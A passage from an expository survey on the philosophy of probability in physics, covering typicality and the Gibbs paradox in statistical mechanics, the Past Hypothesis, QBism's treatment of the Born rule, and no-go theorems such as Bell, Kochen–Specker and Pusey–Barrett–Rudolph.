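Their second criticism is Albert's objection again. Heat would still flow from hot bodies to cold ones even if everyone's beliefs were irrational or everyone made mistakes in arithmetic. If the reply is that only *rational* credences count, then there is a correct $\rho$ whatever anyone thinks, and entropy is no longer subjective. Jaynes would not have minded this conclusion, since he always maintained that the information settles the probabilities, but it means that entropy has its value even if nobody holds those credences.

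The third criticism is that $S_G$ depends only on how widely a density is spread, not on how the microstates it covers behave. A density confined to the left half of the box has the same Gibbs entropy as the filaments it turns into an hour later, even though the gas exerts pressure on the right-hand wall only at the later time.

### Typicality

Goldstein and colleagues rely on typicality instead of credences about microstates. A property is typical of a set if nearly all the set's members have it. For microstates, volume determines what counts as "nearly all". Melting, for example, is typical of the microstates of ice in warm water.

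They compare this with the digits of π, which are not random and could not have been different. Still, each digit from 0 to 9 makes up between 9.9% and 10.1% of π's first million decimal places, as it does in nearly all sequences of that length. A physicist can likewise say that a block of ice behaves as nearly all the microstates in its macrostate would, without assuming that anything picked its microstate at random.

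An attraction of this approach is that it doesn't need one correct probability distribution. Typicality depends only on which sets of microstates are tiny, and these are the same under many distributions over the early universe. Albert and Loewer's uniform distribution, by contrast, gives a precise probability to every event, including that intelligent life evolves on Earth and travels to the moon. Goldstein and colleagues doubt that such numbers mean much. Because we can observe only one universe, we could reliably distinguish two distributions only by an event that is nearly certain under one and nearly impossible under the other.

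"Nearly all by volume" may be just probability under another name. Whether it is depends on how one gets from "nearly all such microstates lead to melting" to "expect this ice to melt". That inference needs a rule that one should expect an individual case to go the way nearly all cases go. The rule is very close to Kolmogorov's Principle B, with "tiny volume" in place of "very small probability".

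The rule also needs a reason to measure by volume rather than by some measure concentrated on the exceptions. Goldstein, Huse and colleagues (2017) give one in a footnote to *On the nonequilibrium entropy of large and small systems*, where they say that their use of "typical" assumes roughly equal prior probabilities for the microstates in a macrostate. This assumption makes typicality depend on probability, at least in that paper.

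At a given energy, lukewarm water takes up nearly all the phase-space volume available to the contents of a glass, yet glasses with ice in them are common. Myrvold concludes that we can't judge what is probable from phase-space volume alone. A defender of typicality has to say which set the ice should be typical of, and the present macrostate is only part of the answer.

Probabilities in the middle of the range are harder still. In Wallace's example of the magnet, up and down each take up nearly half the volume, so neither is typical. Goldstein and colleagues reply that among a large number of identical magnets, it is typical for about half to be up. This gives the right frequency, but roughly as with von Mises, we have no number to assign to a single magnet unless some preparation procedure supplies one. So typicality can replace probabilities near 0 and 1, while those in between become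 frequencies in large collections. In *The Meta-Reversibility Objection*, Meacham doesn't count typicality as a rival to the chance and credence readings, since people on either side could adopt it.

### What moves the ice

The simplest reply to Albert is that the initial microstate and the laws of motion made the ice melt, and nobody thought ignorance did. The probabilities explain only why we should have expected it to melt. Meacham, in *Contemporary Approaches to Statistical Mechanical Probabilities*, attributes versions of this reply to several philosophers, including Roman Frigg and Jos Uffink, but thinks it has a serious drawback.

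Textbooks explain the spreading of a gas by noting that nearly all its microstates lead to spreading. Most people who hear this feel that they understand the gas better. If only the exact microstate and the laws explain anything, these people are mistaken. It also becomes hard to see why physicists accepted statistical mechanics in the nineteenth century, since they already knew that gases spread. The standard explanation of photosynthesis would also fail to explain why plants make sugar in sunlight, because it relies on chemical reactions that are only overwhelmingly probable.

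The credence side doesn't have to accept this consequence. Nearly all the microstates, by volume, lead to melting. This is a fact about ice and the laws of motion, and it would be true even if nobody had any beliefs. Anyone can cite it to explain why the melting didn't depend on the molecular details. Credence comes in only when someone treats volume as a guide to what to expect. On this view, Albert is right that ignorance doesn't explain the melting, but his objection doesn't refute the credence reading of the probabilities.

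Albert's own account has trouble excluding the observer's knowledge. According to Huggett, Albert proposes to treat as equally likely all the microstates compatible with the information we have. Huggett objects that what we know can no more melt ice than what we don't know. Using all the microstates in the system's current macrostate instead would avoid this objection, but it fails in an example from Albert's book, where a device prepares a gas so that its entropy will start to fall in exactly an hour. After 59 minutes the gas looks ordinary, and a uniform distribution over its macrostate wrongly predicts that nothing unusual is about to happen. The right probabilities depend on the gas's history as well as its present appearance.

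### Mixing two gases

A bolder reply is that entropy does depend on people and that this isn't a problem. Jaynes liked to quote the physicist Eugene Wigner's remark that entropy is "an anthropomorphic concept". Maxwell had similarly regarded heat as the energy of motions that we can't direct as we please, so that to Maxwell's demon, heat and work would be the same thing. Clausius's definition of entropy depends on the distinction between them. Myrvold points out that Boltzmann's formula also depends on people, because someone has to choose the large-scale quantities that define a macrostate and decide how finely to divide them.

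Mixing gases shows how much the entropy can depend on this choice. Suppose a partition divides a box into equal halves, with $N$ molecules of gas on each side at the same temperature and pressure, and someone removes the partition. If one gas is argon and the other neon, each expands to twice its volume and gains an entropy of $Nk\ln 2$, so the total rises by $2Nk\ln 2$. If both are argon, putting the partition back restores the original situation as far as anyone can tell, and the entropy doesn't rise. With $10^{23}$ molecules on each side, the difference is 1.9 joules per kelvin. Physicists call this the Gibbs paradox. It is puzzling because the increase stays at $2Nk\ln 2$ however alike the two gases become, then drops to zero when they are identical.

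In *The Gibbs Paradox* (1992), Jaynes imagines that argon comes in two kinds that no known experiment can tell apart. Chemists who remove a partition between them will calculate that the entropy stays the same, and none of their experiments will contradict this. Then someone discovers a substance that dissolves only one kind. Chemists could use it to make pistons that let only one kind through, so that each gas pushes a piston as it expands into the other half. At 300 kelvin this could yield up to about 570 joules of work. Just removing the partition loses the chance to get this work, and for chemists who can make such pistons, the entropy rises by 1.9 joules per kelvin.

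Jaynes concludes that both groups are right about the experiments they can do. The second law, as the first group applies it, would fail only if someone from the second group intervened and produced work that the first group had thought impossible.

Boltzmann's formula gives the same two answers. If we define macrostates by the overall density of argon alone, the gas is in equilibrium from the start. If we define them by the density of each kind, removing the partition lets the gas move into a macrostate $2^{2N}$ times as large. Goldstein and colleagues accept that deciding what "looks the same" has a human element, but argue that this element becomes less important as the number of particles grows. That is true of where exactly to draw the boundaries between macrostates, but not of which quantities to include, because $2Nk\ln 2$ grows in proportion to $N$.

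They can better answer that people choose variables according to their interests, but Boltzmann's entropy for those variables is objective. Similarly, a car's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the road or to another car, but it isn't a matter of opinion. The entropy of mixing is 1.9 joules per kelvin or zero depending on which variables we choose, whatever anyone believes. The heater case is different because the room's temperature is one of Alice's variables, and she just hasn't read the thermometer. Jaynes's argon example supports the claim that entropy depends on the choice of variables, but not the claim that it depends on whether anyone has measured them.

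### The ice five minutes ago

The probabilities so far have concerned the future, and applying them to the past gives absurd results. Suppose a glass of warm water contains a half-melted ice cube, and we spread credence evenly over all the microstates that fit this description. Nearly all of them correctly predict a more melted cube in five minutes' time. If we reverse the velocity of every molecule in each microstate, the glass looks the same and the set of microstates has the same volume. But if a reversed microstate leads to a more melted cube, the original came from one. Nearly all the microstates therefore have a past in which the ice was *more* melted five minutes ago and then froze by an extraordinary accident.

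Remembering that you put a whole ice cube in the glass doesn't help, because brains and photographs are physical systems too. In nearly all the microstates, by volume, that contain a photograph of a whole ice cube, the photograph also formed by accident. Myrvold points out that anyone who concluded from this that their records formed by accident would lose their reason for believing in the laws of motion, because the evidence for those laws consists of records of past experiments.

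Parker defends the credence reading in *Thermodynamics, Reversibility and Jaynes' Approach to Statistical Mechanics* (2006). Parker thinks statistical mechanics was never meant to describe a system's actual history, and that the difference between past and future in thermodynamics is a difference in what we can infer. Wallace describes the natural way to develop this view. We usually know a great deal about what happened five minutes ago, and this extra information hardly changes our predictions about the ice but greatly changes our conclusions about its past.

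We learn about the past through present memories and records, whose reliability is in doubt. Parker argues that our records fit together as they would if they were accurate, and that this is good evidence that they are. Most people would agree, but someone who sets their credences in proportion to phase-space volume can't, because states in which false records happen to agree take up far more volume than states in which the records are true. Parker's argument therefore works only for someone whose credences already favour an orderly past.

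Wallace also worries that a difference in what people know can't explain why they remember the past but not the future, because people are themselves physical systems.

### A law about the beginning

Albert's solution is the Past Hypothesis, the postulate, also used by Loewer, that the universe began in a low-entropy macrostate. Roger Penrose has estimated that the universe's initial entropy was below its maximum by about $10^{123}$ times Boltzmann's constant. We spread probability evenly over that initial macrostate and keep only the microstates that lead to what we see today. In nearly all of these, the ice cube in the glass was larger five minutes ago and photographs formed in the usual way. Huggett notes that predictions about the future hardly change, because microstates with strange futures are an equally tiny minority with or without the Past Hypothesis.

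Anyone who thinks the probabilities describe the world, and not just our information, must assume the even spread at only one time. Wallace shows that if the assumption held at every moment, entropy would be higher both before and after any given moment. Entropy at noon would then be both higher and lower than at one o'clock, which is impossible. The earliest time is the natural choice because there is no earlier time at which the assumption would wrongly imply higher entropy.

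Meacham argues that the Past Hypothesis has to be a law. A uniform distribution over all possible initial states gives the small macrostate it describes almost no probability. If the hypothesis were only a claim about how things happened to begin, nobody whose credences matched these probabilities could believe it. A law changes the probabilities by ruling out the other initial states.

This works for someone who takes the probabilities to be chances. For someone like Jaynes, who derives them from a principle of indifference, Meacham thinks the problem returns because we aren't certain what the laws about the beginning are. One possible law requires a low-entropy macrostate, and a rival requires a high-entropy one. If we should apply indifference by favouring larger macrostates when we don't know how the universe happened to begin, we should do the same when we don't know how it was *required*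 to begin. Jaynes favoured large macrostates because they take less information to specify, and this is equally true in both cases. The high-entropy law then gets nearly all the credence, and if that law holds, our memories are almost certainly false.

Jaynes might reply that physicists should compare proposed laws as they compare other theories, by simplicity and fit with the evidence, and not by the volume of phase space that each law allows. That seems right, but preferring simpler laws is different from applying the principle of indifference, and the evidence consists of the records in question.

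Believers in chance avoid the problem because, on their view, laws don't have chances of being true. They can begin with a high credence in the Past Hypothesis. So can de Finetti and Myrvold, neither of whom derives credences from indifference. Meacham's argument is therefore a problem only for Jaynes's version of the credence reading. A familiar drawback of de Finetti's view, however, is that someone can start with a low credence in the hypothesis, regard every photograph and memory as an accident, and still be perfectly coherent.

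Believers in chance can't easily do better by appealing to evidence. Huggett gives the example of a photographic plate with a line across it. The line shows that a particle passed through a detector only if the plate was in place and unexposed beforehand. To know that, we need another record, such as a note in a lab book, which we can trust only if we know something about the book's earlier condition, and so on. Albert ends this regress with the Past Hypothesis, which he supports by its success in accounting for what we observe. But most of what we have observed is in the records, so the support is circular. Huggett also finds it hard to believe that everyone who reads a lab book relies on knowledge of the Big Bang.

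## Quantum probabilities as personal credences

A credence about melting ice reflects uncertainty about which microstate the ice is in. Standard quantum theory has no such hidden details for a spin, so a credence of 1/2 in "up" must be about what a physicist will find when they measure the spin.

Caves, Fuchs and Schack (2001) developed this idea in *Quantum probabilities as Bayesian probabilities*, assuming that a quantum state is a state of knowledge. On their view, two people who know as much as possible about a system must agree on its state. The idea later became QBism, which Fuchs and Stacey (2025) defend in its current form in *QBism, Polishing Some Points*. QBism treats a quantum state as a state of belief, and two people can assign different states to the same system however much they know.

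Such readings are a minority view among physicists, though not a rare one. In July 2025 the journal *Nature* published a survey of more than 1,100 researchers. About 36% favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, a loose family of views that goes back to Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg. Another 17% chose interpretations on which quantum states represent information or belief, and 15% chose many worlds. The 17% includes people who interpret quantum states less subjectively than QBists do, so the share of QBists must be smaller.

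### What follows from one certainty

The early argument asks how much freedom a person has in assigning quantum probabilities. Quantum theory represents a system by an abstract space, whose number of dimensions $D$ is the largest number of results that a single measurement can perfectly distinguish. For an electron's spin, $D$ is 2. Each possible result corresponds to a direction in this space, and a complete measurement to $D$ directions at right angles. (These are not directions in the laboratory. Up and down are opposite in the laboratory but at right angles in the abstract space.)

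Caves and colleagues make three assumptions:

1. Every set of $D$ perpendicular directions corresponds to a possible measurement, which gives exactly one of the $D$ results.
2. A person's credences about each measurement don't permit a Dutch book, so they add up to 1.
3. The credence in a result depends only on its own direction, and not on which other directions complete the measurement.

Suppose $D$ is 3, and two measurements share a direction. One consists of $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the other of $a'$, $b'$ and $c$. By the third assumption $c$ gets the same credence in both, so by the second the credences in $a$ and $b$ must have the same total as those in $a'$ and $b'$. Every direction belongs to infinitely many measurements, and each one adds a constraint of this kind. In 1957 the American mathematician Andrew Gleason proved that if $D$ is at least 3, the only credences that satisfy them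 all have the form

$$p(\psi) = \langle\psi|\rho|\psi\rangle$$

for some density matrix $\rho$. This is the Born rule. A density matrix is the general form of a quantum state, a $D \times D$ table of numbers that also covers mixtures and parts of entangled systems.

In the quantum Dutch book argument, a physicist is certain that a measurement will give the result $\psi$ but prices a $1 ticket on $\psi$ at $0.90. A bookmaker can buy the ticket, leaving the physicist certain to lose ten cents. To avoid this, the physicist's credence in $\psi$ has to be 1. The only density matrix that gives $\psi$ a probability of 1 is the pure state $\psi$, which gives any other direction a probability equal to the squared cosine of its angle to $\psi$ (or, with complex numbers, the squared size of an inner product). Certainty about one result therefore fixes the probability of every result of every other measurement.

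In classical physics, Maxwell's demon, who knows everything about a gas, gives every result a probability of 0 or 1. Maximal information in quantum theory "is not complete and cannot be completed", as Caves and colleagues put it, and even a person who knows as much as possible has to give most results a probability between 0 and 1.

They use the same reasoning to explain why frequencies match quantum probabilities. Suppose a physicist has the same maximal information about each of a thousand spins. The argument then leads to a single state for the whole collection, in which the results are independent and each spin has the same probability of coming out up. If that probability is 0.854, the physicist should be nearly sure that the share of ups will be close to 0.854. Nobody can justify treating coin tosses as perfectly alike and independent in this way, because being sure that they were all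 alike would require knowing everything about each one, and then the results would be predictable.

The Dutch book argument supports only the second assumption and the step from certainty to a probability of 1. A person who violated the third assumption wouldn't face a sure loss, because nobody can perform both measurements on the same system, and bets on the one not performed are cancelled. The third assumption comes from the structure of quantum theory, as Caves and colleagues acknowledge.

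Gleason's theorem also doesn't cover the simplest case, where $D$ is 2. Each direction then belongs to only one measurement, so the third assumption has no effect. Suppose a physicist is certain that a spin is up along one axis, and assigns a credence of $(1+\cos^3\theta)/2$ to finding it up along an axis at an angle $\theta$ to the first. These credences satisfy all three assumptions, but at 45° the credence is 0.68, while the Born rule gives 0.85. In 2003 the physicist Paul Busch covered this case by extending the theorem to a wider class of measurements, which can have more than $D$ results. QBists have since used that class heavily.

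### Measuring a state that nobody knows

In quantum-state tomography, experimenters measure a long series of systems emitted by a device in several different ways to find out their "unknown quantum state". This raises the same problem as measuring a half-life. If a state is somebody's knowledge, whose knowledge are the experimenters looking for?

In quantum cryptography, the sender of a message knows each particle's state, and an eavesdropper doesn't. But nobody needs to know the state of the light that comes out of a laser and a crystal. Caves and colleagues use a drawing of a man hidden inside the device to illustrate how absurd it is to insist that someone must know the state.

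Their solution is a quantum version of de Finetti's theorem, which R. L. Hudson and G. R. Moody first proved in 1976. If an experimenter judges the systems exchangeable, the experimenter's state for $N$ of them has the form

$$\rho^{(N)} = \int P(\rho)\; \rho \otimes \rho \otimes \cdots \otimes \rho \; d\rho$$

where the product contains $N$ copies of $\rho$, and $P(\rho)$ is a probability density over density matrices. This is also what someone would write who believed that the device kept producing the same state $\rho$ and didn't know which. The experimenter can therefore reason as if there were a man in the box, while the only state that anyone really assigns is $\rho^{(N)}$, which the experimenter knows.

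For example, suppose Alice and Bob measure 3,000 spins from one source, a thousand along each of three perpendicular axes. They find 800 up along x, 500 along y and 800 along z. Each updates $P(\rho)$ by Bayes' theorem. Even if they began with quite different densities, both will now expect about 80% of further spins to be up along x, 50% along y and 80% along z. As with coins, this works only if neither ruled out such a state at the start.

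The theorem depends on physics as well as coherence. It fails in a version of quantum theory that uses real numbers instead of complex ones. In that theory, an experimenter could judge a series of systems exchangeable and yet have expectations that no distribution over states of a single system would reproduce.

### The Born rule as advice

In textbooks, a physicist starts with a quantum state and a description of the measuring device, and uses the Born rule to calculate probabilities. Fuchs and Stacey think this makes the state look more basic than the probabilities. In their view a person begins with expectations about various measurements, and the Born rule is a standard for how these should fit together.

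Their example is a spin that Alice could measure along x, y or z. Count each up as +1 and each down as −1, so that the average she expects along any axis lies between −1 and 1. Suppose her averages are 0.6, 0 and 0.6, which match the counts from the 3,000 spins. Now she considers a fourth axis, the diagonal halfway between x and z. Ordinary probability theory puts no restriction on the average she expects there, since it concerns a different experiment, and she can perform only one of the four on any given spin. The Born rule leaves her no choice. It requires

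$$\frac{0.6 + 0.6}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.85$$

which means a credence of about 0.92 in up.

Alice may find 0.85 too high, perhaps because she has often measured along that diagonal and feels sure that the average will be nearer 0.7. Her four expectations are then inconsistent under the Born rule, but the rule doesn't determine which of them she should change. She could keep 0.7 for the diagonal and lower her averages for x and z to about 0.5 each, or leave z unchanged and lower x to 0.39. A density matrix is a convenient summary of expectations that are consistent with each other.

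Some combinations of averages are wrong even before she considers a fourth axis. Averages of 0.8, 0 and 0.8 would require an average of 1.13 on the diagonal, which is impossible because no single result exceeds 1. In general, the squares of the three averages must add up to no more than 1, so the permitted combinations fill a ball of radius 1. The sum is 0.72 for averages of 0.6, 0 and 0.6, which are permitted, and 1.28 for 0.8, 0 and 0.8.

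A bookmaker couldn't exploit someone who held the forbidden averages, because a credence of 0.9 in up along x and another of 0.9 in up along z are each coherent. Fuchs and Stacey accept this, and describe the conflict as one between a person's wish to do well in the world and the character of that world, rather than a purely logical one. This is an important change from the early argument, which relied on the Dutch book. It makes the Born rule advice that people learned from experience, and it gives QBists an answer to the charge that they turn physics into psychology. Alice's averages are her own, but everyone needs exactly three of them, and they must lie in a ball whoever holds them. In a different world, the sound advice might involve five numbers and some other shape.

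### Writing the rule without a quantum state

If quantum states are just credences, we should be able to write the Born rule using only probabilities. QBists do this with a reference measurement, whose probabilities contain all the information in a density matrix. In $d$ dimensions (the $D$ of the early argument), it needs $d^2$ results. The most symmetrical kind is a SIC, short for "symmetric informationally complete". Each of its results $R_i$ corresponds to a pure state, and every pair of these states overlaps equally. For a spin, the four states are spin-up along directions that point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron.

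Suppose Alice is about to make some other measurement, and wants a credence $Q(E)$ in a particular result $E$. She imagines a different experiment, in which the system goes through the reference measurement first. Let $P(R_i)$ be her credence that the reference measurement would give $R_i$, and $P(E \mid R_i)$ her credence that $E$ would follow. For a SIC, the Born rule becomes

$$Q(E) = \sum_i w_i\,P(E \mid R_i)$$

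where the weight $w_i$ of each reference result is $(d+1)\,P(R_i) - 1/d$.

When she performs both steps, the ordinary law of total probability gives her credence in $E$ as $\sum_i P(R_i)\,P(E \mid R_i)$. The Born rule connects this experiment to the one in which she leaves out the reference measurement.

Suppose Alice is certain that a spin is up along z, and one corner of the tetrahedron points along z. Her credence is 1/2 for that corner's result and 1/6 for each of the other three. If that corner's result occurs, a later measurement along z is certain to give "up". After any of the other results, the probability of "up" is 1/3.

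| Reference result | Alice's credence | Probability of up afterwards | Weight in the Born rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner along z | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Each of the other three | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 |

With the reference measurement, her credence in up is $\frac12 + 3 \times \frac16 \times \frac13 = \frac23$. Without it, the last column gives the correct value, 1.

If the spin already had a reference result and the measurement merely revealed it, skipping the measurement should make no difference, and the answer would be 2/3 both times. Fuchs and Stacey take the difference between the two answers to show that a measurement doesn't reveal an existing value. They also reject the common remark that quantum physics breaks the rules of probability. The law of total probability applies within one experiment, while the Born rule relates two experiments that nobody can perform together on the same spin.

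All the terms in the formula have the same status, so $P(E \mid R_i)$ is a personal credence like the rest. These conditional credences amount to a description of the measuring device, so QBists conclude that what a device measures is also the user's judgement. Bohr would not have accepted this, because he wanted scientists to describe their apparatus in unambiguous classical terms.

It isn't obvious that SICs exist, because in ten dimensions, for example, one has to choose 1,800 numbers to satisfy 4,950 equations. In December 2025 physicists knew solutions in every dimension from 2 to 196 and in scattered others up to 45,372. Gerhard Zauner had conjectured that a SIC exists in every finite dimension, and the question turned out to depend on deep number theory. Building on work by Danylo Radchenko and Campbell Wheeler, Appleby, Flammia and Kopp (2026), in *The twisted convolution identity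 and ghost r-SICs from finite quantum dilogarithms*, completed one of the two missing steps on 30 September 2026. A paper of 4 October supplied the other, which was part of a conjecture by the mathematician Harold Stark. Van Loo and Oggier (2026), in *Real Fiducial Vectors Only Exist in Dimensions d ≡ 3 (mod 4)*, therefore treat Zauner's conjecture as proved, and Fallon and Iverson (2026), in *Conference signals*, report that a solution has been announced. However, DiCapua (2026), in *Shimura Reciprocity for Real Quadratic Fields*, which includes checks dated 3 November, still assumes Stark's conjecture.

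QBism never depended on this result. Less symmetrical reference measurements were already known to exist in all dimensions, and they lead to a more complicated formula with the same content. A more serious concern is that the simple formula may not capture what is special about quantum theory. In *Redesigning Quantum Theory*, a dissertation that Fuchs supervised, Weiss (2026) finds rules of the same form in a wide range of imaginary theories, and even in some situations with an ordinary classical explanation. So the formula alone can't be all that quantum theory adds to probability. Weiss gets further with 3-designs, which are larger and even more uniform reference measurements. A table of the probabilities of each result of such a measurement, given the previous result, is enough to work out exactly which credences quantum theory permits.

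### Collapse and distant particles

After a measurement, physicists replace the old quantum state with a new one. If the state is a physical thing, this "collapse" is an abrupt physical change, and it is hard to say what triggers it or when. If the state is Alice's credences, the collapse is a change in her expectations after a new experience.

But the change isn't the same as learning a fact about the spin. Suppose Alice expects averages of 0.6, 0 and 0.6 for the spin along x, y and z, so her credence in up along x is 0.8. If she then measures the spin along z, her credence in up along x becomes 0.5 whichever result she gets. If she had only discovered something that was already true, her possible new credences would have to average 0.8. QBists regard a measurement as an action on the world that helps to create its result, and collapse as the agent's response to that result.

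The advantage is clearest when two particles are far apart. Suppose Alice has one of a pair of entangled spins, and Bob has the other in a distant city. She expects their results to be opposite whenever they measure along the same axis, but for each spin separately she assigns a credence of 1/2 to up and 1/2 to down. If she measures hers along z and finds it up, she becomes certain that Bob's will be down along z. If she measures along x instead, she becomes certain of his result along x. The state she assigns to Bob's spin therefore depends on which axis she chose for her own measurement.

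Einstein argued that the real condition of the distant spin can't depend on that choice, so the quantum state can't be its real condition. Caves and colleagues start from this argument. They also cite an experiment with entangled photons in which Hugo Zbinden and colleagues found that any physical influence between the two sides would have to travel at least ten million times as fast as light. The credence reading doesn't need such an influence. When Alice phoned Bob at the bus stop, his credence that a bus was coming rose at once, even though the call had no effect on the bus.

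The comparison is imperfect, because the bus was already on its way. Einstein hoped that the spins, too, already carried their results, but Bell's theorem rules this out if no influence travels between them. QBists instead say that a result is an experience of the person who makes the measurement, and that the instrument is an extension of that person, like an artificial hand. Bob's result becomes part of Alice's experience only when she hears about it, and his message can't travel faster than light. QBists want anyone to be able to apply the theory to anything, including other people making their own measurements, as in the puzzle known as Wigner's friend.

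### Why even certainty is only belief

After Alice finds her own spin up along z, she assigns a probability of 1 to "down" for Bob's spin. In 1935 Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen proposed that if someone can predict a result with certainty without disturbing the system, something real in the system must correspond to it. If QBists accepted this criterion, Alice's certainty would reveal a fact about Bob's spin that either existed all along or came into being when she measured hers. QBists deny both, so they have to reject the criterion. Fuchs and Stacey do so by treating a probability of 1 as a belief like any other, which can be wrong even when someone is completely sure of it.

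If a probability of 0.999 measures how strongly Alice expects a result, it would be odd for a probability of 1 to describe the world instead. Her certainty depends on what she believes about the source and the alignment of her magnets, and someone who distrusted the magnets would assign a different state. If she is certain of spin up and the detector shows down, a QBist will say that nothing in nature forbade it. She would probably check her equipment and then revise her beliefs.

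QBists such as Fuchs and Stacey reject von Mises's collectives, Popper's propensities and Lewis's chances, each of which would be something in the world that makes quantum probabilities correct or incorrect. On their view, nothing behind measurement results keeps them in line with the Born rule. They apply this without exception. When someone objected that the lowest-energy state of hydrogen between the galaxies surely wasn't anybody's degree of belief, they replied that it was.

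QBists also depart from Jaynes here. The 2001 paper credits him as an inspiration and ends with a long quotation in which he describes quantum theory as laws of nature and incomplete human information scrambled together into an omelette. Its claim that maximal information dictates a unique state was in his spirit. But someone has to judge that the information is maximal, and once certainty counts as belief, another person can be just as certain of something else. The only remaining requirement is that each person's credences be internally consistent, which was de Finetti's position.

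The physicist Markus Müller has questioned whether the two positions differ. He argues that people disagree because they have had different experiences, so if we could list everything a person has seen, known and remembered, there ought to be one right set of probabilities for that person. Fuchs and Stacey reply that nobody has such a list, because a person's beliefs are never complete, and that assigning a probability always involves some leap of faith. This shows that no one could use Müller's rule, but the rule could still exist. De Finetti's point about priors is a stronger reply, because even a complete list of experiences gives a probability only when combined with a prior, and coherence doesn't select one.

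QBists also disagree with Jaynes about the physics. They think there are no hidden causes of the kind Jaynes expected physicists to find, and that a person who knew everything there was to know about a spin would still have to bet on the result of measuring it.

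## What quantum credences are about

Einstein, like Jaynes, hoped that credences about quantum measurements would turn out to be about facts already settled before the measurement. Myrvold's 2021 book recounts that he compared quantum states to the probability densities of classical statistical mechanics. On this view, Alice's credence of 1/2 in "up" concerns some hidden fact about the spin. QBists think it concerns a result that doesn't exist until she measures.

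### Knowledge of hidden facts

Spekkens's *In defense of the epistemic view of quantum states* describes a small invented world in which Einstein's idea is true. The simplest system in this toy theory is always in one of four real states, numbered 1 to 4. Two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the state, for example "Is it 1 or 2?" and "Is it 1 or 3?" The theory's main principle is that an observer can know at most half of what there is to know about the state, so they can know the answer to only one of the two questions. This allows six states of maximal knowledge, which match the results of measuring a spin along three perpendicular axes.

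| Axis | Certain of up | Certain of down |
|---|---|---|
| z | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 |
| x | 1 or 3 | 2 or 4 |
| y | 2 or 3 | 1 or 4 |

Suppose Alice knows that the state is 1 or 2, then measures whether it is 1 or 3 and gets the answer yes. The state before the measurement must have been 1. If she knew it was still 1, she would know the answers to both questions, which the principle forbids. So the measurement must have disturbed the system, leaving it in 1 or 3 with equal probability, and she is no longer certain about z. Measuring a real spin along x has the same effect on what anyone can predict about z.

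The toy theory also has a counterpart of entanglement. Someone can know that two systems are in the same state without knowing which state it is. If Alice finds that her system is in state 1 or 2, she learns that Bob's is also in 1 or 2, and nothing happens to Bob's system. Spekkens also finds analogues of interference, teleportation and the rule that nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. He takes the number of these analogues as evidence that quantum states are states of incomplete knowledge.

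The toy theory isn't a rival to quantum theory. In it, someone with maximal knowledge of a simple system gives every result a probability of 0, 1/2 or 1, so it can't reproduce the 0.854 for a spin at 45°. The more serious limitation is that its hidden facts are local (a measurement on one system can't affect a distant one) and non-contextual (a result doesn't depend on what else someone measures at the same time). Spekkens accepts that quantum states can't be knowledge of facts like these, and has no good answer for what they are knowledge about.

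### Bell, Kochen and Specker

The physicist John Bell proved the result about locality in 1964. Take two entangled spins that always give opposite results along the same axis. Alice measures hers at 0° or 90°, and Bob measures his at 45° or −45°. In three of the four combinations, their axes are 45° apart, and quantum theory gives opposite results a probability of 0.854. In the fourth, with Alice at 90° and Bob at −45°, the axes are 135° apart, and quantum theory gives matching results a probability of 0.854.

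Suppose each spin has a preset result for each axis. If Alice's result at 0° is up, the first two relations require both of Bob's results to be down, and the third then requires Alice's result at 90° to be up. That is the opposite of Bob's result at −45°, which breaks the fourth relation. Any list of four results satisfies at most three of the four relations, so the four probabilities can't average more than 75%. Quantum theory puts each of them at 85.4%.

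*A Heptalemma for Quantum Mechanics* (DeBrota and List, 2026) derives the same limit in its usual form, in which a combination of correlations can't exceed 2. Quantum theory predicts a value of $2\sqrt{2}$ for this combination. The proof also covers hidden facts that fix only the probability of each result. Experiments have conclusively violated the limit.

For the credence reading, this means that no coherent assignment of credences to the sixteen possible lists of answers yields the quantum probabilities. Frequentists have the same problem, since no collection of particle pairs with such lists has the frequencies that quantum mechanics predicts. The argument assumes that Alice's measurement doesn't affect Bob's spin, and that their choices of axis are independent of the hidden facts. Anyone who wants to keep hidden facts must give up one of these assumptions.

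In 1967 Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker proved a theorem that doesn't need distant particles. If a quantum system's state space has three or more dimensions, the results of all possible measurements on it can't all be both fixed in advance and independent of what else someone measures. This also follows from Gleason's theorem, because a complete list of such non-contextual results would amount to giving every outcome a credence of 0 or 1, and no density matrix does that.

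Asher Peres and David Mermin later found a very short version for two spins. Here $x_1$ stands for the result, +1 or −1, of measuring the first spin along x, and so on. An entry such as $x_1x_2$ is the product of two results, and physicists can measure this product without learning either result.

| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1x_2$ |
| $y_2$ | $y_1$ | $y_1y_2$ |
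| $x_1y_2$ | $y_1x_2$ | $z_1z_2$ |

Physicists can measure the three quantities in any row together, or the three in any column. Quantum theory predicts that the three results will multiply to +1 in every row and in the first two columns, but to −1 in the third column. If all nine values existed beforehand, their product would have to be +1 multiplied by rows and −1 multiplied by columns, which is impossible. Anyone who believes in hidden facts therefore has to say that at least one entry's value depends on whether someone measures it with its row or its column.

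Neither theorem excludes hidden facts that are non-local and contextual, and a quantum state might still be incomplete knowledge of those.

### The Pusey–Barrett–Rudolph theorem

In 2012 Matthew Pusey, Jonathan Barrett and Terry Rudolph asked whether two different quantum states could correspond to the same underlying reality. This seems possible if a quantum state is only information. In the toy theory, for example, "up along z" and "up along x" share state 1. The proof uses two devices, each able to prepare a spin in either of these quantum states.

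1. Suppose the two preparations sometimes leave a spin in the same underlying state. More exactly, whichever one a device makes, there is a probability of at least $q$ that the other could have produced the same underlying state.
2. If the devices work independently, there is a probability of at least $q^2$ that this is true of both spins. The underlying states of such a pair are compatible with all four combinations of settings.
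3. Someone now performs a certain joint measurement on the two spins, which has four possible results. The Born rule gives these probabilities:

| Settings | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 | Result 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z and z | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| z and x | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| x and z | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| x and x | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

4. For a pair that is compatible with all four settings, the measurement still has to give some result. Suppose it can give result 3. Then result 3 will sometimes occur when the settings are x and z, although quantum theory gives it a probability of zero. Every other result also has a zero in one of the rows, so each leads to the same contradiction, and $q$ must be zero.

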